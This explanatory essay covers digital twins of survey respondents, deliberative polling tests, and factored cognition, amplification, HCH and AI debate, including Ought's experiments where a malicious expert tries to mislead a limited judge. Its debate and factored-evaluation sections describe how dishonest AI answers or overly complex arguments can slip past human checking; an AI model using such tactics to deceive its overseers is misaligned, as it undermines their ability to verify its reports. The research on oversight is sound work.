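In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran 19 new studies, in which a total of 1,784 of the same people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article. Twins built from a person's full record had an accuracy of 0.748. Twins given only the person's demographics reached 0.746, a difference that could be due to chance, and a model given no information about the person reached 0.734. Compared with these simpler simulations, rather than with people's own consistency, the extra 500 answers seem to add almost no accuracy.

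The full record did raise the correlation between twins and people, which measures whether twins tend to give higher answers when their humans do, from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197. Correlation can rise without accuracy improving. Suppose two demographically similar people rate themselves 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might predict 3 for both, missing each by one point. Twins based on the full record might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still misses each by one point.

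Peng and colleagues found too little variation between twins in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins' answers were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and were more favourable to technology than people's own answers.

Newer models probably don't fully explain the difference from Park's results. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none clearly improved on GPT-4.1. The choice of questions may matter more, because Park's simulations used survey answers and conversations about people's lives to predict other attitudes and circumstances, while Peng's studies often asked about unfamiliar things. In Park's study, the richer simulations also agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation of nobody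 in particular 64% of the time.

Results from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 twins. The twins could reproduce an average effect while providing little information about which people differed from it. Shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged. That might not matter to a company testing an advertisement, but Ruth's assistant needs to predict Ruth's own judgments. Newer models and richer information helped on some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need to ask.

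*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality tests. Models that predicted people's scores with a low average error often made predictions close to what they would have guessed for anyone, though GPT-4 was a partial exception. A model simulating Ruth may also answer more consistently than she does and still be wrong about her. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 23 of 31 models repeated their answers at least as reliably as people do when they retake a survey.

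### Does a simulation predict what people would conclude?

These studies all tested twins against people's ordinary answers to surveys, games and experiments. Nobody asked people to research the questions or discuss them, even before the retests. A twin that scored perfectly on these tests would reproduce Ruth's quick answers, including the hasty ones.

Digital twins are often less hasty than the people they copy. One of Toubia's tasks offered a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing the recipient, against a flu that kills 10% of the people it affects. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that twins gave significantly more deliberate, analytical answers than their humans, with either of the two models used to produce them. Toubia and colleagues ask whether twins are "improved"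 humans. If they are, their errors might be good predictions of what people would say after more thought.

The vaccine example shows why this assumption would be risky. Some people who refused the vaccine would probably change their minds once they compared the two risks. Others might decide on reflection that it is worse to die from something they chose to do than from an illness. A twin that accepts the vaccine on behalf of nearly everyone doesn't distinguish between these two groups, and its answer may only be the one the underlying model tends to give.

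Testing such predictions requires data from people who have deliberated. Political scientists collect this data in deliberative polls, which *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes as a way to find out what a representative group would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue. Organisers survey the participants, give them balanced information, let them discuss the issue and survey them again. Average opinions often shift substantially between the two surveys.

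*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used one of these polls, America in One Room, to test five language models. The poll brought together 526 registered voters in 2019 to discuss subjects such as immigration and healthcare. Each model played voters matched to the participants on 13 demographic attributes, answered the questions, read the briefing and answered again. The researchers compared how the models' answers and the real voters' answers changed on 72 questions, though three of the models answered only 20 of them, for 100 simulated voters.

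No model's answers changed the way people's did. The clearest failures were on five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether they think clearly. After deliberating, people became 0.21 points less hostile on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. Voters played by GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile. Those played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, five to seven times the human change. Those played by DeepSeek V3 hardly changed. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, where it moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 questions.

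Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini then became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the change in people who had discussed politics. The briefing's arguments could not have caused this drop. Having the simulated voters deliberate together reduced GPT-5.1's reversals but made Gemini's exaggeration much worse.

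This is the closest of these studies to a test of predicting considered judgments, but it has two large limitations. The models had only each voter's demographics, which Park and Peng both found to be a weak basis for simulating individuals. In the main test, the models also received only the briefing, while the real voters talked in moderated groups and questioned experts. A model could fail here because it poorly represents how people change their minds, or because it lacked information about these people or what they had heard.

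A fairer test would start with a long interview, as Park's study did, then predict what the same person concludes after deliberating. None of the studies described here has done this. Some existing deliberation events would be suitable. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three that surveyed participants before and after, some with a control group that only answered the surveys. A researcher would need to interview the participants before the event.

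She would also have to choose carefully how to score the models. Suppose Ruth quickly answers 100 questions with two options each, and would change ten of her answers after a weekend's thought. A model that just repeats her quick answers gets 90 right. Another model predicts 20 changes, including eight of the ten she would make. It gets only 86 answers right, so it looks worse on accuracy, even though the first model missed every change.

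The second model would be more useful to the assistant, as long as the assistant didn't simply act on its predictions. Ought wanted models that can detect their own uncertainty and request guidance from a person. Here the assistant could ask Ruth to reconsider the 20 answers the model flagged. She would correct eight of the ten hasty ones while thinking carefully about only a fifth of the questions.

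## Breaking a hard judgment into small questions

Some questions are too big for Ruth to settle alone. Suppose her town is about to vote on a dam, and she asks her assistant what she would conclude if she could study the plan properly. The engineering report is 600 pages long, the geologists disagree about the rock, and some of her neighbours would have to move. No one person can check all of this, so nobody can give the assistant a reliable judgment of the whole plan to learn from. But a hydrologist could check the flood estimates, an accountant could check the budget, and Ruth could say how much her neighbours' homes matter to her compared with cheaper electricity. Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into many small tasks, each done by someone who sees only a small part of the problem.

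### Workspaces and trees

Stuhlmüller explained how this could work in a talk that Ought (2018) published as a transcript. Each worker gets a workspace with one question. She can write notes, ask sub-questions or reply. Every sub-question opens a new workspace, where a different worker has the same options, so the questions form a tree with the original question at the top. The top workspace has a budget, which limits the size of the tree, and each worker divides her share among her sub-questions. A worker who thinks flood risk is the main issue can give most of her share to a sub-question about it.

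The workspaces are isolated, so a worker sees only her own question and the answers to her own sub-questions. She also has perhaps 15 minutes, too little time to build up an understanding of the whole problem that she never writes down. Developers therefore get a complete record of the reasoning to train a model on, and any bad conclusion must follow from steps that some person endorsed. Ought considers this a much better starting point than rewarding a system for its results alone, though far from a guarantee.

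A worker who has 15 minutes to answer a question can't read a 600-page report. Workers can instead pass on a pointer, a short reference to something large, and open only the parts they need. One worker might ask whether any chapter contradicts the report's summary. The next could pass on a separate question about each chapter without reading any of them.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* also describes a simpler arrangement with no branches. Workers take turns on the same problem, and each leaves notes for the next. This increases the total time spent, but every worker has to absorb the notes and add something useful before her time runs out, whereas in a tree she can leave whole subjects to other people.

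### The dam, two levels down

The first worker gets the question "Should this town build the dam?" and asks four sub-questions. Other workers split those again into questions small enough to answer directly.

| First level | Second level: factual | Second level: needs a value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| What would the town gain? | How much electricity would the dam produce in a dry year? How many homes would it protect from a flood like the last one? | How much does cheaper electricity matter compared with safety from floods? |
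| What would it cost? | What did similar dams cost to build and maintain? How many families would have to leave the valley? | What would make up for losing a home of forty years? |
| What could go wrong? | How likely is the dam to fail within a century? | How large a risk is it acceptable to impose on the people living below? |
| Is the gain worth the cost and the risk? | Would flood walls and solar panels do the same job for less? | How much should costs today count against benefits in fifty years? |

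The value judgments remain, but they are smaller, and most of the facts are now separate from them. Ruth can say what risk of failure she would accept without knowing any geology, and leave estimating that risk to a geologist who may not share her values.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, work through a similar tree for comparing two public transport systems. They point out that combining the answers also takes value judgments. Choosing the questions does too. If nobody asks about the graveyard in the valley, it will not affect the final judgment, and nobody will be able to tell from the answers in the table that it was left out.

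### Amplification and distillation

Amplification makes a question-answerer stronger by letting it ask copies of itself sub-questions. Suppose Ruth could ask two copies of herself for help with the dam, and each copy could ask two more. One round of amplification gives a tree of 3 workspaces, two rounds give 7, and ten give 2,047, which would take about 512 hours at 15 minutes each. Twenty rounds give about 2.1 million workspaces, or 60 years of work without a break. Even if software handled 90% of those workspaces, people would still have to do about 210,000.

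Distillation trains a fast model to give the answers the whole tree would give. After the first round, developers train a model to imitate Ruth and her two helpers. In the second round, Ruth consults two copies of that model, so she gets the benefit of a tree of 7 while using only 3 workspaces. If the imitation were perfect, ten rounds would give her the answers of the full tree of 2,047. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person answering questions with the help of a model M. The developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

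In practice, Christiano and colleagues run four processes at the same time:

- A person answers some questions by putting sub-questions to the current model.
- A second model learns to predict which sub-questions she asks and how she combines the answers.
- The second model takes her place and works with the first to answer many more questions.
- The first model trains on those answers.

At the start, the first model's answers are random, so the person has to rely on what she can work out alone. The model learns her simple answers, she uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too.

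Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The method needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the tests don't show whether people can split up real problems.

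The model gets no separate score for good answers. The answers it learns to give depend on how the person combines the parts, which usually involves both facts and values. Christiano and colleagues therefore present amplification as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning that needs no explicit model of human error. Amplification still assumes that people make few enough mistakes on small questions for the larger answers to improve.

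Distillation also loses some of the benefit of recording every step. The trained model imitates only the tree's answers and may reach them in a completely different way, so Ought expected developers to also need tools for inspecting how the model works.

### A person consulting copies of herself

If the tree had no limit, Ruth could consult copies of herself, who could consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody could build it, but it precisely defines a person's judgment after unlimited thought. In 2016, Christiano considered it the best such definition he had, though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

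In HCH, all the value judgments are Ruth's. If the tree were made up of different people, a stranger could look up the cost of similar dams as well as she could, but would answer a question about losing a home according to their own values. It still isn't obvious that HCH would reach the conclusion Ruth would reach after a year of study, because a great deal of thinking is spread across the tree and each copy of her does only a little of it.

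### Producing an answer and checking one

People can also use a tree of questions to check an answer that somebody else proposes, which Ought calls factored evaluation. In the laser eye surgery example, each expert gives the patient a list of factors to think about, and she can't tell which list is better. But if she asks which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, she can read the posts and see which expert reported them correctly. Answers like this help her compare the two lists, and the better list helps her decide which expert is right about the surgery.

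Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Using the tree to produce a plan for the dam requires coming up with a site, a design and the alternatives. Using it to check a plan only requires deciding whether the plan is better than a rival, and experts can supply the best argument on each side. If the experts are AI models, developers can use the tree's verdicts as a reward in training. This risks also rewarding a plan whose flaws happen not to be covered by any of the questions.

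### Debate

Checking every branch is slow. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method that explores only one path through the tree. Two AI systems state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave more true and useful information, and that system wins and the other loses. Each side does best by attacking the weakest point in the other's case, so the debate should narrow to a claim that the judge can check.

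Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that the reservoir would flood 300 of the valley's 1,024 homes, and the other, Bob, disagrees. The judge has no time to survey the valley, so she asks Alice for separate totals for the northern and southern halves. If the overall figure is wrong, either at least one of these totals is wrong too or they don't add up to it. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice splits it again, and after ten splits they are arguing about a single house, which the judge can find on a map. The judge has to check only that house and some addition, rather than all 1,024 homes. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. The procedure depends on Bob being able to find the mistake, since otherwise he may send the judge to a house that Alice has counted correctly.

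Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how far this could go. They replace the judge with a fast computer program, H. If H only checks an answer x to a question q, it can handle a class of problems called NP, which ask whether some x makes H(q, x) true. In a debate, Alice wins if she has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ from her opponent, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H accepts her case. If the debaters are perfect and the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate covers a class called PSPACE, which is thought to be much larger than NP. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, even if the solution would take an astronomically long time. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy, because human judges are not programs and real debaters are not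 perfect.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with factored cognition, since both end in claims small enough for a person to handle. In amplification, independent copies answer the sub-questions, while in debate the answers come from systems that each defend a position. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument so long and complicated that an honest opponent has no simple reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites work by Barnes and Christiano for this problem.

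Value questions may also be harder to narrow down than factual ones, such as how many homes the dam would flood. The case for the dam could rest on a dozen considerations, none of them decisive alone, and a single path through the debate shows the judge only one. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They say experiments would be needed to find out whether people can judge such debates. They also worry that judges may just keep their existing beliefs, especially on moral questions.

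### How errors add up

Suppose the argument for the dam has four steps, and the town accepts it only if every step passes. A judge is right about each step 90% of the time, and her errors are independent. A sound argument then survives with probability

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

so the town rejects about a third of the sound arguments it hears. It does better with bad ones. An argument with one false step gets through only if the judge misses that step and passes the other three, which happens 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 7% of the time.

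One remedy that Irving and colleagues suggest for biased judges is a majority vote. If five independent judges consider each step, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.9914

A sound argument now passes 0.9914⁴ ≈ 97% of the time, and one with a single false step passes less than 1% of the time. This takes 20 judgments instead of four. The extra judges help more with longer arguments. With 20 steps, a sound argument passes 12% of the time with one judge per step and 84% with five.

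As with repeated questions to one person, the gain disappears if the judges always make the same mistakes, and the four-step argument again holds up only 66% of the time. If instead all five are wrong together on 5% of steps and their other errors are independent, the argument holds up about 81% of the time, and adding more judges barely helps.

The people judging the dam may well share mistakes, because they read the same newspaper or all find it hard to imagine a risk of one in 10,000. The problem is worse with copies of one person. HCH avoids conflicts of interest by using only Ruth, but any mistaken belief she holds firmly will appear in every workspace where it matters. On value questions, people may disagree without anyone being mistaken. If three out of five townspeople would accept the risk of the dam failing, the other two haven't necessarily misjudged their own values.

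### What may not divide

Some understanding takes months to acquire. Ought gives the example of a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader has developed a feel for the subject by solving many easier problems, but a worker who sees the problem for 15 minutes has not. Stuhlmüller suggested that workers in the tree could write out the meaning of the relevant chapters explicitly, though he said he wasn't sure how. Values can also depend on experience. Someone who has farmed the valley for forty years may know what its loss would mean without being able to explain it in a note to a stranger.

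Insights can also be hard to break into small questions. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* considers the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for sudden solutions that he couldn't fully explain. In one puzzle, the houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a formula that solved the puzzle for streets of any length.

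Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A tree of ordinary people might never find Ramanujan's formula, but they can easily check its answer for this street, house 204 out of 288. The numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706, and so do those from 205 to 288. A moral insight, such as an expert's claim that the town should give the river itself some weight, is harder to check because no calculation can confirm it.

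Some harms can also appear only when the parts are combined. Suppose separate workers consider whether the valley could manage without its shop, whether the school could move to the next town, whether the bus could take a longer route and whether 30 families could leave. Each worker reasonably finds the change bearable. Together the changes would destroy the village, but no worker was asked whether it would survive. Adding more judges to each step wouldn't help, because every judgment was correct.

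Critics of decomposition think companies show how common such problems are. Engineers on a team spend much of their time explaining things to one another because their parts of the work overlap. A fault in one component may be easiest to fix by changing another, or by noticing that the customer never needed the feature. Replacing ten engineers with a hundred who each spend a tenth of the time would probably wreck the project. The critics see a similar problem when a business owner who knows what she wants asks a lawyer to draft a contract, since she would usually get a better contract if she knew the law herself. Ruth could likewise get a worse answer if the workers who understand dams have to guess which details she would care about.

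A very large tree could also favour persuasive answers over true ones. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores her question and replies that the town urgently needs to hear about some danger. If the message is alarming enough, the workers above her may pass it on. With millions of workspaces, a few such messages are likely to arise, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people find hardest to ignore. This can happen even if everyone is honest. Some critics doubt more generally that a tree of people would be a good guide to what anyone ought to value, because people often reason badly and with too much confidence, particularly about morality.

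### Replies to the critics

Christiano and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from human organisations, which often do much better than individuals. They also think copies of a model would be easier to coordinate than employees, because copies have no careers to protect or rivals to outdo and can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel. The collaboration can also be inefficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the next model can learn from the difference.

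The critics answer that well-meaning colleagues also misunderstand one another, and that even people who share a goal find it hard to tell how much of a burden a request will be for someone else. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that removing office politics would remove most of the difficulty. The argument from small gains is better, but it requires a gain in every round, and an improvement in the first round is little evidence of one in the tenth. If trees get worse as they grow, as the critics believe large organisations do, the process could stop well short of Ruth's considered judgment.

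Ought also replies that a tree of workspaces can in principle run any computer program, so if it fails on some problem, that is because the workers couldn't find the right way to split it up. They can use the tree to look for one. The first worker asks "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then, in a second sub-question, asks for the result of following that approach. With a larger budget, the first question can become a large investigation, and the workers can also ask how best to conduct it.

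For the dam, someone could ask what towns have most often overlooked when making similar decisions. The answer might be that they considered each loss separately, so a worker could then ask what life in the village would be like after all the changes. This method works well for harms that people have seen before. It works less well for a new kind of harm, and even less well if choosing a good approach requires understanding that takes months to acquire.

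Theory alone can't settle the argument, so Ought planned to try decomposition on problems where it seemed likely to fail. Its list included puzzles that people often solve only after a night's sleep, textbook exercises, checking politicians' statements, and personal questions such as where to go on holiday.

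## What Ought's decomposition experiments found

Ought began with easier problems than the ones on its list. By July 2018, it had tried decomposition only informally, with one person filling in every workspace. That person had already seen the whole question, so these trials couldn't show what happens when each worker sees only a part. Over the next year and a half, Ought ran experiments in which groups first had to produce answers and then, from March 2019, had to check answers from somebody else.

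### Producing answers in small pieces

In late 2018, groups of 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions. In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They used Mosaic, a web app Ought had built for such trees of questions, and usually had 90 seconds for each workspace. Ought (2018) reported that they solved only a few of the problems they attempted.

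The main obstacle was the extra work that splitting a question creates. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split, and each session lasted only an hour. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. This is plausible for SAT passages, but the sessions didn't show it.

Ought changed the design as problems came up. It had planned for a person to assign the workspaces, but this proved too difficult, so it used software instead. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting the text entering or leaving a workspace, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced oracles, people with full background information and unlimited time, who answered the sub-questions that seemed least informative. This saves a lot of work, but the experiment then tests only the branches that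 somebody thought were doubtful.

Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

A separate project supported the claim that a tree of workspaces can run any computer program. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, wrote software called Affable that records how a person answers a question and reuses those steps later. He tried it on the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. After Elkins worked through two short expressions by hand, Affable could evaluate all the others without him. But he was following exact rules, which nobody has for judgments such as whether to build a dam.

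### Programming in relay

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a second set of trials for Ought, called Relay, in which programmers took turns on the same problem. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to the next person. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One simple example asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The programmers didn't have to split the problem into sub-questions, because Ought wanted to see what strategies they would come up with.

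By Ought's count, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, which took about 47 hours in total. They solved four of the problems. This result is weak evidence about whether such problems can be solved in pieces, because the average problem received only about 70 minutes of work, and a single player would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Some players couldn't have solved these problems alone in any amount of time, and Ought had no comparison group of people working alone.

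In the longest chain, 41 players worked on a problem without solving it, probably because one line of code was wrong from early on. No one found the mistake during their ten-minute turn. In other chains, the notes grew so long that a new player could spend a whole turn reading them.

Players seemed to do better when they used part of their turn to help the next person, by simplifying the notes, writing tests for finished parts or listing clear next steps. Most needed several attempts to learn to do this, because it meant giving up some of their own progress on the problem. Ought didn't think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were best.

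### Why Ought switched to checking

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers to factored evaluation, in which people compare answers that experts propose. It did so partly because it had found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subquestions. Ought could have experts ("oracles") answer most of the subquestions directly, and let an opponent choose which of the rest to explore by looking for a place where decomposition would fail. But that experiment would already be close to factored evaluation.

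Ought also saw little point in using a tree to reproduce answers that experts or conventionally trained AI models could already give. It expected checking an answer to be easier than finding one in many cases, as with a Sudoku.

The remaining reason is that comparing answers provides training information that example answers don't. A model can imitate answers written by people, but its attempts will rarely match them exactly. Suppose a worker lists the nouns in a sentence as "dog, park, ball". One model answers "dog, park" and another answers "dog, park, quickly". Both are wrong, but the worker's list doesn't show which is worse. A judge can compare the two answers and choose the better one, and developers can use her choices as a reward.

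### A judge who can read 650 characters

The patient considering laser eye surgery can't tell which expert to trust because both know far more than she does. Ought created a similar gap in knowledge using album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to choose between two answers about what the reviewer thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters, or about a hundred words. Two experts could read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Neither expert could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appeared, but the malicious one could misrepresent what it meant.

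Suppose the honest expert answers that the reviewer admires the singer but finds the album dull, and the malicious one answers that the reviewer considers it her best work. The judge asks what the last paragraph says about the songs. Each expert answers, and a different judge, who has the same reading limit and can also ask further questions, decides which answer is honest. Eventually a judge has to decide without asking anything, perhaps because a quotation makes the honest answer clear. The chosen answers then go back up the tree to the first judge. The method is reliable only if the honest answer wins even when the malicious expert is very skilled.

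By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending a combined 150-plus hours a week on these experiments. Ought wrote, "We haven't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably in this reading comprehension context." It didn't report how often the honest expert won, so it's hard to say how far the method was from working.

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win. Participants did find some interesting tactics, but many of these were suited only to the rules of the game or to Pitchfork reviews. They and Ought's staff also wrote down several more general strategies:

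- Split each answer into separate claims and ask for evidence for each one.
- Ask the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, and which parts are likely to mislead.
- Always ask the experts what procedure to use for comparing the answers, then follow it.
- Ask for a complete argument in a standard format at the start, then check it.

Ought thought none of these was enough on its own, and that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, would have to work intensively on strategies. If that is right, Ruth's town couldn't expect its residents to discover the right questions with just the plans for the dam and two experts.

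Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage, and one such mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought therefore planned to give the same small task to several people and have them vote, which multiplies the amount of work.

The trees of sub-questions were already too big. One ran for more than two months without answering the top question, after 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. Ought called this an extreme example, but the rules made large trees likely. If every judge used all six questions, the three levels below the first question would contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 sub-questions. Ought then tried a version in which the experts agreed to explore a single path and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This made the game similar to debate, which saves effort in the same way.

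### Film reviews, one step at a time

For its last published experiment, reported in January 2020, Ought made the task smaller. The experts wrote their whole argument in advance, and the judges only rated its steps.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert then wrote the best argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the full version, several smaller claims supported the main one, and quotations from the review supported each smaller claim. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

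Each judge saw one step and rated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. Judges were not supposed to see the rest of the argument, whereas judges in a debate usually see the whole debate before choosing a winner. In the top step, judges had to assume that all the smaller claims were true. At least four people rated each step. If any step failed, the whole argument failed and the method counted the main claim as false.

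Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 ratings. It compared three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw quotations that supported it directly, and at depth 2 they rated the full argument, which had 4.2 steps on average. Accuracy is the share of claims the method classified correctly. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims the method accepted.

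| | Depth 0: claim only | Depth 1: quotations | Depth 2: smaller claims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments in the count | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

In the first row, the counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51 arguments that Ought collected, although Ought wrote that it had restricted the analysis to the 49 with enough ratings. The two extra arguments make little difference to the results.

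### How much the settings matter

A more serious problem is that Ought chose the rule for combining the ratings after seeing them. Under this rule, a step passes if a chosen percentile of its ratings is above a chosen threshold. At the 50th percentile, for example, the median rating has to be above the threshold. For each depth separately, Ought picked the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.80.

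The depth 0 column shows how flattering this can be. The judges there had no evidence, and when they had to guess whether each claim was true, they got 20 of 51 right. Yet the chosen settings accepted two true claims and no false ones, which gives perfect precision and an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

At depth 2, Ought also reported what three other pairs of settings would have given.

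| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the last pair, the method did hardly better than rejecting everything. The best accuracy was 0.69, or 34 correct classifications out of 49, and chance could move a figure from a sample this small by about 13 percentage points either way. Ought said its results didn't show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1. That comparison matters most for factored cognition, because there is no reason to build bigger trees if more steps don't help.

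Judges could find some bad steps. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the ratings for each step, nine arguments for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one argument for a true claim. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average rating was above 50%, even when the conclusion was false.

This explains why the best settings at depth 2 were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. The 1st percentile is close to the lowest rating, so one very sceptical judge could nearly always get an argument rejected. Such a rule suits Ought's priority of avoiding false claims, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. It also means that adding judges makes a sound step more likely to fail, because each one might give it a very low rating, whereas under a majority vote extra judges make a sound step safer.

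Longer sound arguments would be rejected even more often. If steps pass or fail independently, a recall of 0.42 over 4.2 steps means a step in a sound argument passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a sound argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time. Ought hoped eventually to use five-level trees and to check claims about whole collections of books, which would require much more reliable steps.

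### How a false claim got through

To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that passed at these settings, although the precision and accuracy it reported for them imply eight. One, in simplified form, was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. Four smaller claims supported it:

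- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that it is spreading despite the ban.

The judges accepted the conclusion, which seems to follow from the four claims. But the reviewer was excited that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, and hadn't expressed the same pleasure about its politics. None of the four claims specifies which aspect of the film made the reviewer glad. The excitement appears alongside three claims about politics, which makes politics seem to be the reason for it.

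A judge could have noticed that this evidence was missing, but omissions are harder to notice than errors. The opposing expert had read the review and could see the problem, but the rules allowed only quotations in reply. The reviewer never denied being glad about the politics, so the expert had nothing to quote.

Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine cases, and that overly complex steps had contributed to eight of the nine. It proposed letting the opposing expert make claims as well as quote. In this case, the expert could have written that the reviewer's excitement was about the art and quoted the relevant passage. Ought hadn't tried this when it published the report.

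Sometimes the reply would have been too long. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and its supporting quotations called the film's characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. The full review, perhaps 5,000 characters long, made this clear by mentioning, for example, that one of them had graduated from college, but it was hard to explain in a 200-character reply.

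The method also rejected 12 true claims at these settings. In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For instance, a reviewer can show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word, and no short quotation would show this. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections.

Ought acknowledged other weaknesses. Its employees wrote the claims and arguments, knew what the experiment was for, and chose claims that suited a two-level argument. Many participants rated more than one step of the same argument, though Ought excluded ratings from people who said this had affected them. Some judges at depth 2 could read 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1, so any advantage of depth 2 may come partly from the extra text.

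### Splitting questions with GPT-2

Ought wanted machines to take over its participants' work eventually, so in 2019 it also tested whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could learn to split questions. In one project, the model broke up questions from the Complex Web Questions dataset, such as which of the schools that the physicist Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system searched Google for the answer to each part and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

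The other project used estimation questions. To estimate how many cells an adult frog of a certain tiny species has, a person might ask for the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, then divide. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. A step that doesn't match isn't necessarily bad, since dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell would work just as well. The model could also learn from the examples only when they were in a very rigid format.

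Ought called these results weak initial evidence that training language models to split questions might be promising. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 was far less capable than current models.

### From forecasting to Elicit

The report on film reviews described several improvements for the next experiment, but Ought published no further experiments of this kind with human judges. It had ended its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and turned to judgmental forecasting, in which people estimate the probability of future events by reasoning about them. The first version of Elicit helped forecasters express their estimates as probability distributions, track changes in their beliefs and work together.

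Ought soon found that forecasters needed good research and reasoning more than better forecasting software, so it rebuilt Elicit as an assistant for finding and reading scientific papers. Ought said that by August 2022 more than 45,000 people had tried it and about 10,000 were using it each month.

This version of Elicit also split questions into simpler ones. A study is double-blind if neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment, so Elicit could check each group separately. The question about participants leads to whether the study used a placebo, and then to whether a particular paragraph mentions one. A small model can answer that last question and point to the relevant words, and a person can check its answer in seconds.

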